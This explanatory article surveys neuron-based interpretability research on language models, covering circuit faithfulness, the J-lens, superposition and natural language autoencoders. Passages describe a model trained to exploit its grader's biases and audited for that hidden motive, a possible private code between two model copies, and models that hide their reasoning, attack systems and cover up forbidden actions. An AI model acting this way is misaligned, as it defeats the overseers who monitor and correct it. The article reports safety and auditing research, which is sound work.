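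A circuit, meaning a small set of units, should do the task alone, and the rest of the model should fail without it. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and a model with every unit set to its average value scores them equally. A circuit that restores 3.8 points of that gap has a faithfulness of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. If a gap of 0.2 points remains after the circuit is removed, the circuit's completeness is 0.05, where 0 is perfect.

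About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, a result similar to that of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons:

- Researchers had measured activity after the model had multiplied the neurons' activations by a matrix and added them up. The coordinates of that sum are not neurons. Using the activations themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller.
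- The usual way of estimating each unit's effect is noisy in deep models. A newer method called RelP closed most of the remaining gap.

In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate step from city to state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

The experiments weaken the argument that dictionaries are necessary for finding small circuits. Using neurons directly also avoids reconstruction error. But the parts of a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. For example, 200 neurons could control verb agreement while each also does several unrelated things in other contexts.

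### One concept at a time

A neuron could stand for one concept across all inputs, or for one concept at a time that varies with context. Suppose a neuron contributes "password" in half of its contexts and "harvest" in the other half. It contributes only one concept at a time, but someone who sees only that it fired can't tell which.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

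They read a neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens for a given layer is a matrix that converts a direction in that layer into the words it tends to promote. It is made by calculating how small changes to the residual stream at that layer would affect the model's final layer, then averaging the results over many tokens. According to Anthropic, some tokens give very noisy results that corrupt the average, and a later version works mostly by discarding them.

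One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why outputs matter. It fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". It looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, and an automated description based on when it fires did not mention "John".

By this account, the neuron has one consistent effect but would still be a poor detector of either software or scripture. "John" is also a shared name rather than a shared concept, since it refers to different things in the two contexts. Passing the bridge feature's tests in other languages and on photographs requires more than a shared name.

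Shone and Dunlap also revisited two other objections to neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that directions keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, although researchers had thought the meaning changes. Facts are indeed spread across neurons, and it usually takes changes to many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader can still follow how the model recalls it.

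In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons by their top passages, descriptions and J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered.

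The search chose the neurons for each task, so these results show that useful neurons exist but are weak evidence about a typical neuron. They fit the distinction between the two kinds of cleanness, because detection becomes less accurate whenever a neuron fires for another reason, while steering depends only on what the neuron adds.

### What remains of the case for superposition

Superposition may still be common even if most neurons are clean. From inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all add their outputs to a residual stream only a few thousand numbers wide. Even the 286,000 neurons needed for one token far outnumber the stream's dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. Concepts can therefore overlap in the residual stream even if each has its own neuron.

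Anthropic found the bridge feature in the residual stream, where there are no neurons to read. One could try to trace the residual stream vector back to the neurons that contributed to it, but attention heads contribute too.

Small networks also show that superposition is possible. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one that Anthropic trained to remember 400 properties with only 30 neurons. Broader concepts don't explain every case in small networks. One neuron in Bricken's one-layer language model responded to both HTTP requests and Korean text, which have no obvious broader concept in common, though superposition is not the only possible cause.

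The 1% figure is evidence against one kind of sharing, in which a neuron that fires for one concept also writes an unrelated one that other neurons must cancel. It is weaker evidence against neurons that serve different concepts at different times. If two concepts occur independently, each on one token in 1,000, only about one in 2,000 of the tokens that contain either will contain both, and the superposition hypothesis relies on such overlaps being rare.

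Another doubt concerns directions in general, including both features and neurons' output vectors. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a language model do four different tasks at four different strengths. Two other vectors each worked for one task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated third task. These vectors may be unusual, because Hewitt trained them to have these effects, but they show that a direction's effect at one strength need not predict its effect at another.

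### What the neuron studies leave out

Nearly all this evidence comes from text. The audits of Qwen3-32B, Goodfire's companion paper, the study of circuits and both posts by Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on text, and the retrained InceptionV1 takes only images. None of this work counted neurons that respond to both text and images. Better evidence about such neurons comes from the older survey of CLIP, where words appeared only inside pictures, and from the LLaVA model whose neurons raters found almost as interpretable as its features.

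It is also unclear how far the results extend to other text models. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the work to transfer, but points out that for models with unpublished architectures, nobody outside the companies that make them knows whether it applies.

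### Describing a whole activation in words

A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation in text, without using individual neurons or a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two copies of the model under study in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one residual stream vector in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the vector from that description alone.

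The researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each vector. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

This reward does not require the text to be readable or true. The two copies could have developed a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries the text did become garbled. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

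A larger problem is that the descriptions often contain false claims, and training did not make these less frequent. For example, given text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

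The researchers can check claims about the input against the text, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model is "thinking". They therefore edited descriptions and observed the effect. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the previous line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each description, and steered the model with the difference between the two. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house".

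Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries with natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded it. An AI auditor had to find this motive. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders' descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Dictionary features identified single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. Neither method was trained on the data that created the motive, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model and so may already have contained information about the motive.

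The method changes the question from what share of features is clean to what share of claims is true. It avoids gaps in a fixed dictionary, but the verbalizer could infer things that the vector doesn't contain, whereas a feature's activation comes from a simple calculation that anyone can repeat. It is also slow, and reading every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a model to write example texts instead of descriptions. Given a direction, the model writes text that should activate it strongly, which researchers can check by running the text through the original model. Its examples activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features held out of its training, though those features may still be polysemantic.

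Both methods were trained on text, although Claude Opus 4.6 also accepts images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the J-lens to models that take images, using one matrix per layer to represent how intermediate states affect the language model's final layer. The extended lens can therefore read the activity a picture produces, but it gives related words rather than a full description, and it doesn't measure how many units are multimodal.

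### The change of priorities at Anthropic

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original long-term aim of breaking models into interpretable parts and explaining how those parts produce behaviour. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

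Part of the reason is that models increasingly reason without writing down their steps, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what caused this.

The team also found that fully explaining a model's mechanisms was difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving easier. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The change reflects what the team needs and can now do. It does not settle whether most features are clean, because a monitor can work with a few well-tested features or none.
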